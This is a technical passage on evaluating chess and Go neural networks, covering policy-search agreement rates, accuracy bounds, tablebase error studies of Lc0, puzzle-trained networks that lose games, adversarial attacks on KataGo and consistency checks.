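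The same network can have different agreement rates on different test sets, depending on the mix of positions. Suppose a network agrees with the search in 98% of obvious recaptures and 54% of other positions. Its agreement rate is 63% if recaptures make up 20% of the test set and 72% if they make up 40%.

Miłosz and colleagues point out that, for a network that plays without search, visit shares are also only a noisy proxy for the best move.

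### The effect of the search budget

With a budget of one node, the engine evaluates only the current position and plays the policy's top-ranked move. The agreement rate is then 100% by construction, however weak the network is.

A longer search has more chances to replace the network's top choice with another move. In the ten-visit example, the network's top choice, A, leads after each of the first three visits, ties with B after the fourth and sixth, and trails after the fifth and from the seventh on. The position therefore counts as agreement if the search stops after three visits, but as disagreement if it runs for all ten.

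A simple model shows what happens over many positions. Suppose the network is right in 60% of them, and the search never gives up a correct top choice. When the top choice is wrong, the search either finds the best move or keeps the mistake. The agreement rate then falls as the search improves:

| Search is right in | Agreement rate | Network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 60% |
| 80% | 80% | 60% |
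| 90% | 70% | 60% |
| 100% | 60% | 60% |

In this model, the share of disagreements equals the gain in accuracy from search. The agreement rate falls to the network's accuracy only when the search plays perfectly. Real searches also replace one wrong move with another and sometimes replace a correct move with a wrong one, so the rate may not fall this smoothly.

Practical search budgets can be far from that limit. Braun's 600-visit search still disagreed with the same network's 10,000-visit search in more than a quarter of positions. In Go, Egri-Nagy and Törmänen analysed one position repeatedly with different budgets. Except in the shortest searches, the visit shares moved further from the policy as the number of visits grew.

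A fair comparison of two networks requires the same search budget for both, and even that may not be enough if each is compared with its own search. A better value output helps the search correct more of the policy's mistakes, which can lower the stronger engine's agreement rate.

### Bounds on the network's accuracy

How often the search is right limits how far the agreement rate can be from the network's accuracy. Let s be the share of positions in which the search is right, and assume again that each position has a single best move.

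If the network and the search agree in a fraction g of positions and the search is right in a fraction s, the network's accuracy is at least g + s − 1, or zero if that number is negative. The search is wrong in a fraction 1 − s of positions, so even if all its mistakes fall among the agreements, both are right in at least g − (1 − s) of positions.

For the highest possible accuracy, suppose first that s is larger than g. In at least s − g of the positions, the search must be right without the network agreeing, so the network is wrong there. If g is larger than s, they must agree on a wrong move in at least g − s of the positions. In both cases the network is wrong in at least |g − s| of the positions, which gives

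max(0, g + s − 1) ≤ accuracy ≤ 1 − |g − s|.

If the network agrees with the search in 63% of positions (g = 0.63) and the search is right in 95% (s = 0.95), the network's accuracy is between 0.58 and 0.68. In a test of 1,000 positions, the search is wrong in 50. The network's accuracy is lowest if it makes the same mistake as the search in all 50, because it is then right in only 580 of the 630 agreements. Its accuracy is highest if it is right in all 630 agreements and also in the 50 positions that the search gets wrong, for a total of 680.

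The range widens quickly for weaker searches. This is what an agreement rate of 0.63 implies:

| Search is right in | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 62% | 64% |
| 95% | 58% | 68% |
| 80% | 43% | 83% |
| 63% | 26% | 100% |

If the search is right at least as often as it agrees with the network, the network's accuracy lies within the agreement rate g plus or minus the search's error rate. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) gives a similar machine learning example, in which a classifier agrees with 90% of a set of labels and 90% of the labels are correct. The classifier's true accuracy could be anything from 80% to 100%, depending on how many of the labels' errors it repeats.

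Knowing how the network's errors relate to the search's narrows the range of possible values for the network's accuracy. If the errors were independent and the network and search never chose the same wrong move, the agreement rate g would be the product of their accuracies. With g at 0.63 and the search's accuracy at 0.95, the network's accuracy would be 0.63/0.95, or about 0.66, which is higher than the agreement rate.

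An assumption from medical statistics suits chess better. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) derives bounds for a new test that has a "tendency to wrongly agree" with an older one, meaning it repeats at least half of the older test's errors. If a network repeats at least half of its search's mistakes, y is at least as large as r, and the accuracy cannot exceed the agreement rate, g. This narrows the range from 0.58 to 0.68 down to 0.58 to 0.63.

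The weak point of these calculations is s, which can be measured directly only in positions with known results, such as the endgames in which Haque and colleagues checked Lc0's policy and searches against tablebases. In other positions, one can only compare the search with a longer search, and the same bounds then apply to the network's agreement with the longer search instead of with the truth. If a network agreed with Braun's 600-visit search in 60% of positions, its agreement with the 10,000-visit search could be anywhere from 32% to 88%.

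### Ties and the maximum agreement rate

Many positions have several best moves, so two players can disagree without either making a mistake. Suppose 60% of the test positions have one best move and 40% have two equally good ones. Two perfect players who break ties at random agree in all of the former and half of the latter:

0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.80.

Their agreement rate is 80%, although both have an accuracy of 100%. If the tied positions had three equally good best moves instead of two, the agreement rate would be 73%.

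Ties between equally good moves also remove the upper bound on accuracy, because the network can disagree with a correct search and still be right. If enough positions have ties, a perfect network could agree with the search only 63% of the time. The lower bound still holds, since the network is correct whenever it chooses the same move as a correct search.

However, the way a search breaks ties depends on the network that guides it. Among equally good moves, PUCT usually keeps that network's top choice, so ties raise the agreement rate instead of lowering it. The random-choice calculation fits better when the search uses a different network or adds noise to the priors.

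Test designers can reduce the problem by counting any move within, say, 0.01 of the best expected score as a match. They can also leave out positions with several nearly equal moves, though the remaining set has a higher share of tactical positions than ordinary games do. Without either adjustment, the result may depend on how the program breaks ties. Ruoss and colleagues, for example, arbitrarily chose one of the tied moves as the correct answer.

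### Finer measures

The agreement rate uses only one move from the policy and one from the search. The position with the check on b4 shows what other measures add. Suppose a long search gives the visit shares and expected scores below, and three networks, X, Y and Z, give these policies (X's is the example policy from before):

| White's move | Visit share | Expected score | Network X | Network Y | Network Z |
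|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to c3 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Bishop to d2 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Knight to d2 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Queen to d2 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

The search chooses knight to c3. Network X prefers a bishop move that is almost as good, Y prefers the queen blunder, and Z agrees with the search but has the blunder in second place. The measures rate them as follows:

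| Measure | Network X | Network Y | Network Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | No | No | Yes |
| Top-three agreement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cross-entropy | 1.06 | 1.41 | 1.36 |
| KL divergence | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Loss in expected score | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.00 |

Top-three agreement means that the move chosen by search is among the policy's three most probable moves. This is an easy test with four legal moves, but with thirty it separates near misses from moves to which the network gives little probability. When the network that Miłosz and colleagues studied failed a puzzle, the solution was its second choice 71% of the time.

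The cross-entropy is the training loss, with the visit shares as the target t(m). Even a perfect prediction has a cross-entropy of 0.90 here, because the search divides its visits. Subtracting this minimum, the entropy of the visit shares, gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

Σ t(m) × ln(t(m)/p(m)),

which is zero when the policy equals the visit shares. One of the Chessformer's developers, Monroe, in *lczero-training*, a version of the Lc0 training code, calls it the reducible policy loss.

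The KL divergence uses the whole policy, but it also penalises harmless differences. If a search splits its visits evenly between two equally good moves and a policy gives them 0.90 and 0.10, the divergence is 0.51, as high as for network Y, which plays a blunder. KataGo's documentation notes that in the limit of perfect play, any policy that gives probability only to optimal moves is equally good.

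Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the moves. It is the number of pairs of moves that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Network X reverses one of the six pairs, so its tau is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. A tau of 1 means identical rankings, −1 means opposite rankings, and 0 means no overall relationship.

In Ruoss and colleagues' comparison, the network trained to predict the best move matched Stockfish's choice almost as often as the network that evaluated the position after each move. But its Kendall's tau, which measures agreement with Stockfish's ranking of the legal moves, was only 0.116, compared with 0.215 for the position-evaluating network. This makes sense, because it was trained to pick the best move and learned nothing directly about the order of the others. Even the network that predicted each move's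 value reached only 0.259. Most legal moves are bad, and tau gives equal weight to misordering two hopeless moves and misordering the two best.

The loss in expected score measures how much worse the network's top choice is than the best move. It is the only measure in the table that distinguishes X's harmless choice from Y's blunder by how much expected score each loses. It requires a reliable score for every top choice, but the search's averages are unreliable for moves with few visits, so one may have to search the position after the top choice separately.

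Backgammon researchers used such a measure alongside full games, which took a lot of computation. In *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search* (2025), playing 5,000 games against the program TD-Gammon at ten seconds per move took about 350 hours on a 32-node supercomputer. The paper also measures the average loss in equity (the expected number of points won) on 800 test positions. TD-Gammon lost 0.0120 points per move when it looked one half-move ahead and 0.0084 when it looked two ahead. Adding a search that simulates games reduced some players' loss by a factor of four or more.

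Monroe adds two measures for networks that will guide a search. One is the share of positions in which the policy gives the search choice at least a certain probability, such as 5%. The other averages 1/p over all positions, where p is the policy's probability for the search choice, to roughly indicate how long a search needs to find the move. This average would be 3.0, 2.9 and 3.3 for X, Y and Z, so the network that prefers the queen blunder scores best. Monroe warns that the measure is inaccurate because search often stops exploring improbable moves unless their value is immediately apparent. It probably also understates the delay caused by very low priors, since the wait for a first visit grows roughly with 1/p².

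The average loss in expected score is the most informative of these measures for a network that plays without search. A network that guides a search needs good probabilities for several moves, so the KL divergence and a count of good moves with very low priors are more useful in that case.

### Policy accuracy in the Chessformer papers

Monroe and colleagues publish policy accuracies for four small networks in an appendix. The networks differ in how they represent the relations between squares, and the test set has 1.4 million positions:

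| Encoding of the squares | Weights | Policy accuracy | Policy loss | Elo without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute position | 3.67 million | 56.6% | 0.363 | 0 |
| Relative position | 3.67 million | 57.5% | 0.346 | 40 |
| Chessformer's, smaller network | 2.51 million | 57.0% | 0.360 | −4 |
| Chessformer's | 4.01 million | 58.5% | 0.330 | 83 |

The accuracies have a margin of error of 0.1 points, so the differences are not due to chance in the selection of positions. The losses are so low that they are probably reducible losses, meaning that the entropy of the visit shares has already been subtracted. Accuracy and loss rank the four networks in the same order.

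In an earlier comparison, Monroe and Chalmers tested networks of about 6 million weights and found accuracies of 57.4%, 58.2% and 59.3%. At this size, doubling the number of weights added about 1.5 points. The two comparisons used different test sets and different versions of the design, so a one-point difference between them means little.

The accuracy figures measure how well a small network predicts the search of an older, larger network. They do not show how often the small network's own search would choose a different move from the network alone. At an accuracy of 58.5%, the network disagrees with the larger network's search in 41.5% of positions, but its moves there are not necessarily bad. Monroe and colleagues note that the maximum accuracy is "well under 100%", because Lc0's self-play is partly random and some positions have several best moves.

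According to Sandmann and colleagues, Lc0's self-play uses the same exploration noise and random choice of moves as AlphaZero's. If two moves are about equally good, the noise may determine which one gets more visits.

Monroe and colleagues do not estimate the maximum, but running the search twice on each test position would give a range for it. Suppose that in a certain position the search chooses A in 70% of runs and B in 30%. A network can match it at most 70% of the time, by always choosing A, while two independent runs agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. In general, if q is the probability of the most frequent choice and c the probability that two runs agree, then

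c ≤ q ≤ √c.

Averaged over all positions, the maximum accuracy also lies between the rate at which two runs agree and the square root of that rate. If two runs agreed in 80% of positions, the maximum would be between 80% and 89%, and a network that agreed with the search in 58.5% of positions would be 21 to 31 percentage points below it. This range accounts only for the randomness of the search, and a network with few weights has a lower maximum.

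### Uses of disagreement in single positions

Disagreement in a single position shows where the search changed the network's estimate, but not which estimate is right. Programmers use this to choose training examples. KataGo does so with a method called policy surprise weighting. Each fully searched position would normally be recorded once, but this method gives every position a base weight of 0.5 and distributes the other half of the total weight in proportion to the KL divergence between the prior and the training target.

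Suppose a game has four such positions with divergences of 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.80. Their weights become 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 2.1. KataGo records the last position twice, with a 10% chance of a third copy, and each of the others at most once. KataGo normally leaves quick searches out of the training data, but it can include one if the result is surprising enough. The documentation lists the method among the larger improvements in KataGo's 2020 training run.

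This sampling biases the policy towards moves that surprised the network. KataGo uses it anyway because its policy only has to suggest moves for the search, and learning rare good moves faster seems fairly harmless. A policy meant to give calibrated probabilities would need a correction. Braun points out that the surprise may also come from noise in the search or an outdated target. This is one reason Braun's program selects only part of its samples this way. The program also caps the measure of surprise at 2.0 so that extreme positions cannot dominate.

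Even a very low prior probability can be informative. KataGo's documentation shows three Go positions in which an older network gave the correct move priors of 0.11%, 0.03% and 0.008%. Each was still higher than the priors of almost all the moves not worth searching. KataGo therefore applies half of its exploration noise to moves that stand out in this way, although nobody has confirmed the benefit in a controlled test.

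Changes in how the search distributes its visits can also help decide how long to search. According to Sandmann and colleagues, Lc0's self-play search stops once further visits barely change each move's share of the visits, measured by the gain in KL divergence per visit. Braun found that stopping when one move has most of the visits is unreliable, because this rule would often have stopped the search in contested positions with moderately concentrated visits, which gained the most from more search. Positions with widely spread visits and positions that were already decided gained little.

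A program could instead predict how much a search will help before starting it. Carlson tested this with Matilda, which combines a human-move network with Stockfish. A small predictor chose between no search, a search to depth 14 and one to depth 21, which took about 15 times as much computation. Carlson concludes that a program can learn where to use its search, and reports that search makes most of its corrections in tactically sharp positions. Carlson's goal was to predict human moves, so the same predictor might not suit an engine meant to find the strongest move. In Allie, Zhang and colleagues instead set the number of visits in proportion to the time they expect a person to think.

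Chess writers use disagreement between a network's policy and search to find surprising moves. *Identifying Brilliant Moves With Leela Chess Zero* filters for moves that Stockfish ranks first but Lc0's policy puts below 2.5%. The filter found nine such moves in the 112 games of the 1959 Candidates tournament. One was Tal's bishop move to f8 against Benko, which clears a square for the queen and had a policy probability of 0.8%.

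The filter misses a famous example, Nigel Short's king march against Jan Timman in 1991, in which White's king walks up the board to join the attack, because even the march's least expected move had a policy of 7.49%. Monroe and Chalmers report that their largest network finds every king move in the march without search. The moves a filter picks out therefore depend on the network used, and a stronger network will leave fewer to find.

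## Where agreement, correctness and playing strength differ

When a network and its search agree on a wrong move, the agreement rate still counts that agreement as a success. Finding such mistakes requires a standard independent of the network. Researchers have used exact results from tablebases, game results, opponents trained to find weaknesses, and simple rules that any correct evaluation must obey.

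### Lc0 against the tablebases

Haque and colleagues tested Lc0 on nine endings with three or four pieces, using every position in which the choice of move can change the result. In three, one side has a queen, rook or pawn and the other has only a king. In the other six, each side has one piece besides its king: queen against queen, queen against rook, rook against rook, pawn against pawn, pawn against queen, or pawn against rook. They counted a move as a mistake only if it worsened the result.

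They compared two networks from the same self-play run. The weak one came from near the start, after 60 updates, and had a rating of 1717 on the project's own scale. The strong one was the best from that run up to May 2021, with a rating of 3062. Each network played its policy's top choice and also guided searches of 400, 800 and 1,600 visits. In a longer version of the study, Haque and colleagues added a random sample of 830,716 positions with queen and rook against queen. These are the shares of positions in which Lc0 made a mistake:

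| How Lc0 chose | Weak network, four pieces | Strong network, four pieces | Strong network, five pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's top choice | 9.99% | 0.231% | 1.857% |
| 400 visits | 0.83% | 0.0035% | 0.086% |
| 800 visits | 0.56% | 0.0012% | 0.052% |
| 1,600 visits | 0.39% | 0.0004% | 0.028% |

The four-piece figures cover 20.6 million positions. The strong policy made five mistakes in 54,031 three-piece positions, and the searches it guided made none.

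Search removed nearly all of the mistakes made by the strong network's policy, cutting them from 47,581 to 89 in the four-piece endings with 1,600 visits. But search did not fully make up for poor training, since the weak network with 1,600 visits still made more mistakes than the strong network's policy alone.

In these endings, a search guided by the strong network is a nearly perfect reference for judging the policy, but it may not be in the middlegame. The policy's error rate was eight times as high in the five-piece sample as in the four-piece endings, and the longest search's was more than 60 times as high. Part of the increase comes from the choice of ending, because queen and rook against queen is difficult.

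The policy was weakest in rare types of position. Only 3.4% of queen-against-rook positions are draws, and the strong policy made a mistake in 2.0% of those, compared with 0.15% of the wins. Across the four-piece endings, its error rate was generally higher at distances to mate that few positions have. This is probably because such positions were also rare in training, but Haque and colleagues did not check the training games. With queen against rook, the 400-visit search made mistakes only in positions a long way from mate.

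### Mistakes that search keeps or adds

In most positions where the search chose a wrong move, the policy's top choice was wrong too. This supports the previous section's assumption that a network tends to repeat the mistakes of its search. But in 19 four-piece positions, the policy was right and all three searches were wrong. These positions account for about a fifth of the 89 mistakes that remained at 1,600 visits. The five-piece sample contained another 27 such positions.

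Whether search corrects the policy's mistake depends largely on the value estimates. In one queen ending, the policy gave a drawing move a probability of 0.107 and the winning move 0.097. The value estimate was much higher after the winning move (0.35 compared with 0.01), so the search switched to that move after a few visits.

In the ending mentioned earlier, where moving the king to d3 or d5 wins but moving it to c3 only draws, both of the network's outputs are highest for c3. Its policy is 0.32 and its value 0.91, compared with 0.28 and 0.85 for d3. The search switched to d3 only after about 12,000 visits.

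Search can replace a good move with a bad one, as in a pawn ending with White's king on a3 and pawn on d2 against Black's king on b1 and pawn on g7. Advancing the pawn to d4 wins, while moving the king to b3 only draws. The policy gives the pawn move a slightly higher probability, but the value estimate is slightly higher after the king move (0.15 compared with 0.11), so the search chose the king move at all three budgets. The win becomes clear only after both pawns have promoted, when White's queen gives a series of checks and captures Black's queen. The search reached those positions after about 2,200 visits and chose the pawn move from about 2,700.

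In one position with queen and rook against queen, searching longer led to a worse move for tens of thousands of visits. The policy chose a winning rook move, and so did the search for its first 36 visits. The search then chose drawing king moves until it reached 80,187 visits, when it switched to another winning move.

All this follows from the PUCT rule, under which the value eventually outweighs the prior. If the value estimates for positions after a bad move are too high, extra visits add more of the same error until the search reaches deeper positions with accurate estimates. How long this takes varies widely. Lc0 never solved 71 of the "forgotten puzzles" that Sandmann and colleagues collected, even with 2,048 nodes.

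A later tablebase study found much higher error rates. Sadmine and colleagues tested Lc0 0.29 and Stockfish 15.1 without search on endings with three to five pieces. Lc0 made mistakes in 1.32% of won positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, while Stockfish made mistakes in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones. With a 400-node search, both made far fewer mistakes in the four sets of positions where search was tried.

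In queen against queen, Lc0's policy had an error rate of about 0.96%, more than six times the rate in the earlier study. Sadmine and colleagues don't say which Lc0 network they used, and they set both engines to a nominal rating of 2850, which may have weakened them. Error rates like these therefore describe only the network and settings tested, not Lc0 in general.

### More puzzles solved, more games lost

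Tablebases can be used to check single moves, but the result of a game also depends on which positions a player reaches and how serious each mistake is. Miłosz and colleagues measured the puzzle accuracy and playing strength of several versions of the 191-million-weight Chessformer network without search.

As described earlier, they continued its training with games it played against itself without search, because a policy trained on visit counts is not trained to play alone. In each position, the program drew a move at random from a version of the policy and calculated

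advantage = (1 − value after the move) − value before the move,

where the value is the expected score of the side to move, from 0 to 1. Training made moves with a positive advantage more probable and moves with a negative one less probable. It ran for 2,000 steps and used about two million moves.

Without restraint, this method keeps strengthening whatever already looks best. One version gave 99.9% of its probability to a single sequence of four half-moves from the starting position. Miłosz and colleagues therefore also trained three versions with a restraint. One rewarded the network for spreading its probability over all legal moves. The other two used the KL divergence, in opposite directions, to keep the new policy close to the original. One direction mainly penalises dropping moves to which the original policy gave a high probability, and the other mainly penalises adopting moves to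 which it gave a low one.

For comparison, they trained one more version for the same number of steps on nothing but puzzle solutions, leaving out all the test puzzles. The results were:

| Further training | Puzzles solved | Hard puzzles solved | Elo compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.85% | 60.0% | 0 |
| Self-play, no restraint | 94.06% | 60.5% | +10 |
| Self-play, reward for spreading probability | 94.90% | 62.3% | −6 |
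| Self-play, penalty for adopting unlikely moves | 94.83% | 62.7% | +16 |
| Self-play, penalty for dropping likely moves | 94.87% | 62.7% | +12 |
| Puzzle solutions only | 96.80% | 68.0% | −258 |

The ratings have margins of error of 8 to 9 points. In the self-play rows, the program chose moves less randomly once the value indicated the game was decided. Without this adjustment, the version with the penalty for dropping likely moves gained 17 points. In 1,000 games against the original network, this version won 361, drew 318 and lost 321.

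Such small gains are uncertain because each version came from a single training run, and the best result out of many is likely to be partly luck. The loss of 258 points is far too large to explain that way. The network trained on puzzles solved nearly half of the puzzles that the original had failed, but it lost 730 of its 1,000 games against the original and won 169.

A network can score well on puzzles and still play very weakly. When Miłosz and colleagues greatly increased the reward for spreading probability, the network still solved 83% of 10,000 puzzles but lost 933 of 1,000 games. Among the self-play versions, the best puzzle solver was the only one in the table rated below the original, although the difference is within the margin of error.

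### Which mistakes self-play corrected

The 100,000 test puzzles contain 231,739 positions in which the solver has to move, and the original network chose a wrong move in 6,840 of them. The correct move was usually its second choice. How often further training corrected the mistake depended on the probability that the original policy gave to the correct move:

| Original probability of the correct move | Positions | Corrected |
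|---|---|---|
| Under 0.05 | 390 | None |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | 1,345 | About 4% |
| 0.15 to 0.30 | 2,897 | 21 to 22% |
| Over 0.30 | 2,208 | About 41% |

These figures are for the two versions held close to the original policy. Their training mostly changed close decisions, and in the corrected positions the wrong move had typically led by only 6.5 percentage points. This makes sense because the training can learn only from moves the network plays, and the network rarely plays a move with a very low probability. A search has a similar difficulty with low priors but can overcome it with enough visits.

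The training also made some decisions worse. The version with the penalty for dropping likely moves failed 383 puzzles that the original had solved, though it solved 1,405 that the original had failed.

Puzzle accuracy also does not measure changes in a network's probabilities that leave its top choice the same. The version rewarded for spreading its probability still found nearly every mate in one, but the probability it typically gave the mating move fell from 0.92 to 0.40. This does not affect a program that always plays the top choice. It could greatly affect a search that uses the policy as its prior, but Miłosz and colleagues did not test their networks with search.

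### Why matching more moves can cost games

Miłosz and colleagues attribute the puzzle-trained network's collapse to the difference between puzzles and the positions in its own games. A puzzle always has a decisive move, often a sacrifice. A network trained only on puzzles sees few positions where the tempting sacrifice fails and a quiet move is best, so it may attack when it shouldn't. This would fit the finding by Sandmann and colleagues that the late layers make the network much stronger overall, but their bias toward safe moves hides some puzzle solutions.

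A slight loss in common positions can outweigh a larger gain in rare ones. Suppose 5% of the positions in a game resemble puzzles. Training corrects three mistakes in every 100 of these but adds one serious mistake in every 200 other positions. In 1,000 positions it corrects 1.5 mistakes and adds 4.75, so the network plays worse even though its puzzle score has risen by three percentage points.

Matching also doesn't measure the size of a mistake. Suppose one player finds the best move in 60% of positions and loses 0.01 of expected score in each of the others. A second player finds the best move in 65%, loses 0.01 in 33% and loses 0.40 in the remaining 2%. The average loss per move is 0.004 for the first player and 0.0113 for the second. Over 40 moves, the second player has a 55% chance of making at least one 0.40 blunder, which is often enough to lose against a strong opponent.

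The agreement rate has the same two weaknesses, since it depends on the choice of test positions and counts every mismatch equally.

### An opponent that looks for shared mistakes

Ordinary games can fail to reveal a weakness if neither player reaches the positions where it matters. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes an attempt to find such positions in Go. The researchers trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker had no access to KataGo's weights, but its search could run the network to predict KataGo's replies.

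The first attacker exploited a quirk of the scoring rules by getting KataGo to pass too early. After the researchers blocked this, a second attacker exploited a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, which KataGo misjudges as safe, and then captures the ring. This attacker won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 97% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, a setting much stronger than the best human players. Human amateurs can beat the attacker, so it doesn't win by playing better Go.

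KataGo typically estimated its winning probability at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Searching longer helped only a little. KataGo lost 82% of 50 games with a million visits per move, and 72% with ten million. The visits all relied on the same network, which incorrectly evaluated most of the positions they reached. In such games, KataGo could lose even if its policy and search agreed on every move.

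People can use the weakness too. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the attacker's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The original attacker also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, a different Go program that it had never trained against.

KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of the self-play games from positions of this kind. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of its games against an updated KataGo with 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested KataGo's later networks and two other defences. Each time, they trained a new attacker against the defended program. These are its results against programs with 65,536 visits per move:

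| Defence | Games lost to the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Self-play from known problem positions, as of May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against a series of attackers | 42% |
| A transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network | 78% |

Training KataGo to defend against a fixed attacker took fairly little computation. After the nine rounds of training, KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers, but new ones used variations of the ring that a human player would handle as easily as the original. One of them, trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train the defended network, won 81% of games against KataGo with 512 visits, but only 4% with 4,096. How well search protected KataGo therefore depended on the attack, and against some attacks it helped little.

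Since the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes it. A program that plays only against copies of itself may never meet an opponent that exploits the weakness. AlphaZero and Lc0 also learned by self-play, so the concern applies to chess in principle, but neither study tested such an attack on a chess engine. Chess engines may be less prone to this kind of error, because the loss of a piece usually becomes visible within a few half-moves, while a ring of stones in Go can take dozens of moves to capture.

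### Consistency tests

Some evaluation errors can be detected without knowing the correct value. If two positions must have the same value but an engine's evaluations of them differ by d, at least one evaluation is wrong by d/2 or more.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this idea to Lc0 with searches of 400 nodes. They used four tests:

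- Rotate or mirror the board. Without pawns or castling rights, the direction of play doesn't matter, so the evaluation should stay the same.
- Play a forced move. If a position has only one legal move, making it should not change the evaluation.
- Play the engine's recommended move. If it is the best move, the evaluation should stay about the same.
- Swap the two sides, so that White gets Black's position and vice versa.

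The first test used 200,000 artificial positions and each of the others 400,000 positions from a database of games. On the scale from −1 to 1, the evaluations differed by more than the following amounts in these shares of cases:

| Test | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or mirrored board | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
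| Forced move | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare but sometimes very serious. In a position from a master game, Lc0 recommended moving a rook to e8 and estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%. After the move, its estimate fell to 0% because White could now force mate.

Lc0 probably did so well on the test that swaps the sides because its network's input encodes the board from the point of view of the player to move, so the original and swapped positions produce nearly identical inputs. Passing that test is weak evidence that an evaluation is right. A consistent engine can still be wrong, since one that rated every position as a draw would pass all four tests.

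Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many large failures on rotated and mirrored boards when they searched specifically for them as when they sampled at random. Stockfish also was mostly consistent but failed some cases of every test.

The main objection to these results is that the searches were too short. A chess player who tried one of the mirrored positions on a home computer found that a similar version of Lc0 evaluated both orientations as winning after about 12,000 nodes, which took a few seconds. The player also doubted that Lc0 is superhuman with so few nodes, but withdrew most of that criticism after one of the researchers pointed to a rough estimate that its rating would be 3000 on a human scale with only 100 nodes. The doubt is more reasonable for the policy alone, because Jenner and colleagues cite a Lichess rating above 2600 for a bot that plays without search, well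 below the best human players.

The objection is right that failures at 400 nodes are weak evidence of how Lc0 plays in a tournament. But failures become rarer only slowly as the search grows, since eight times as many nodes cut their number by a factor of 3 to 6.6. If that trend continued, making them a hundred times rarer than at 400 nodes would take roughly 64,000 to 2.4 million nodes.

The reliability of short searches also matters for judging the policy, because the published policy accuracies of the Chessformer networks measure agreement with searches of only 600 nodes.
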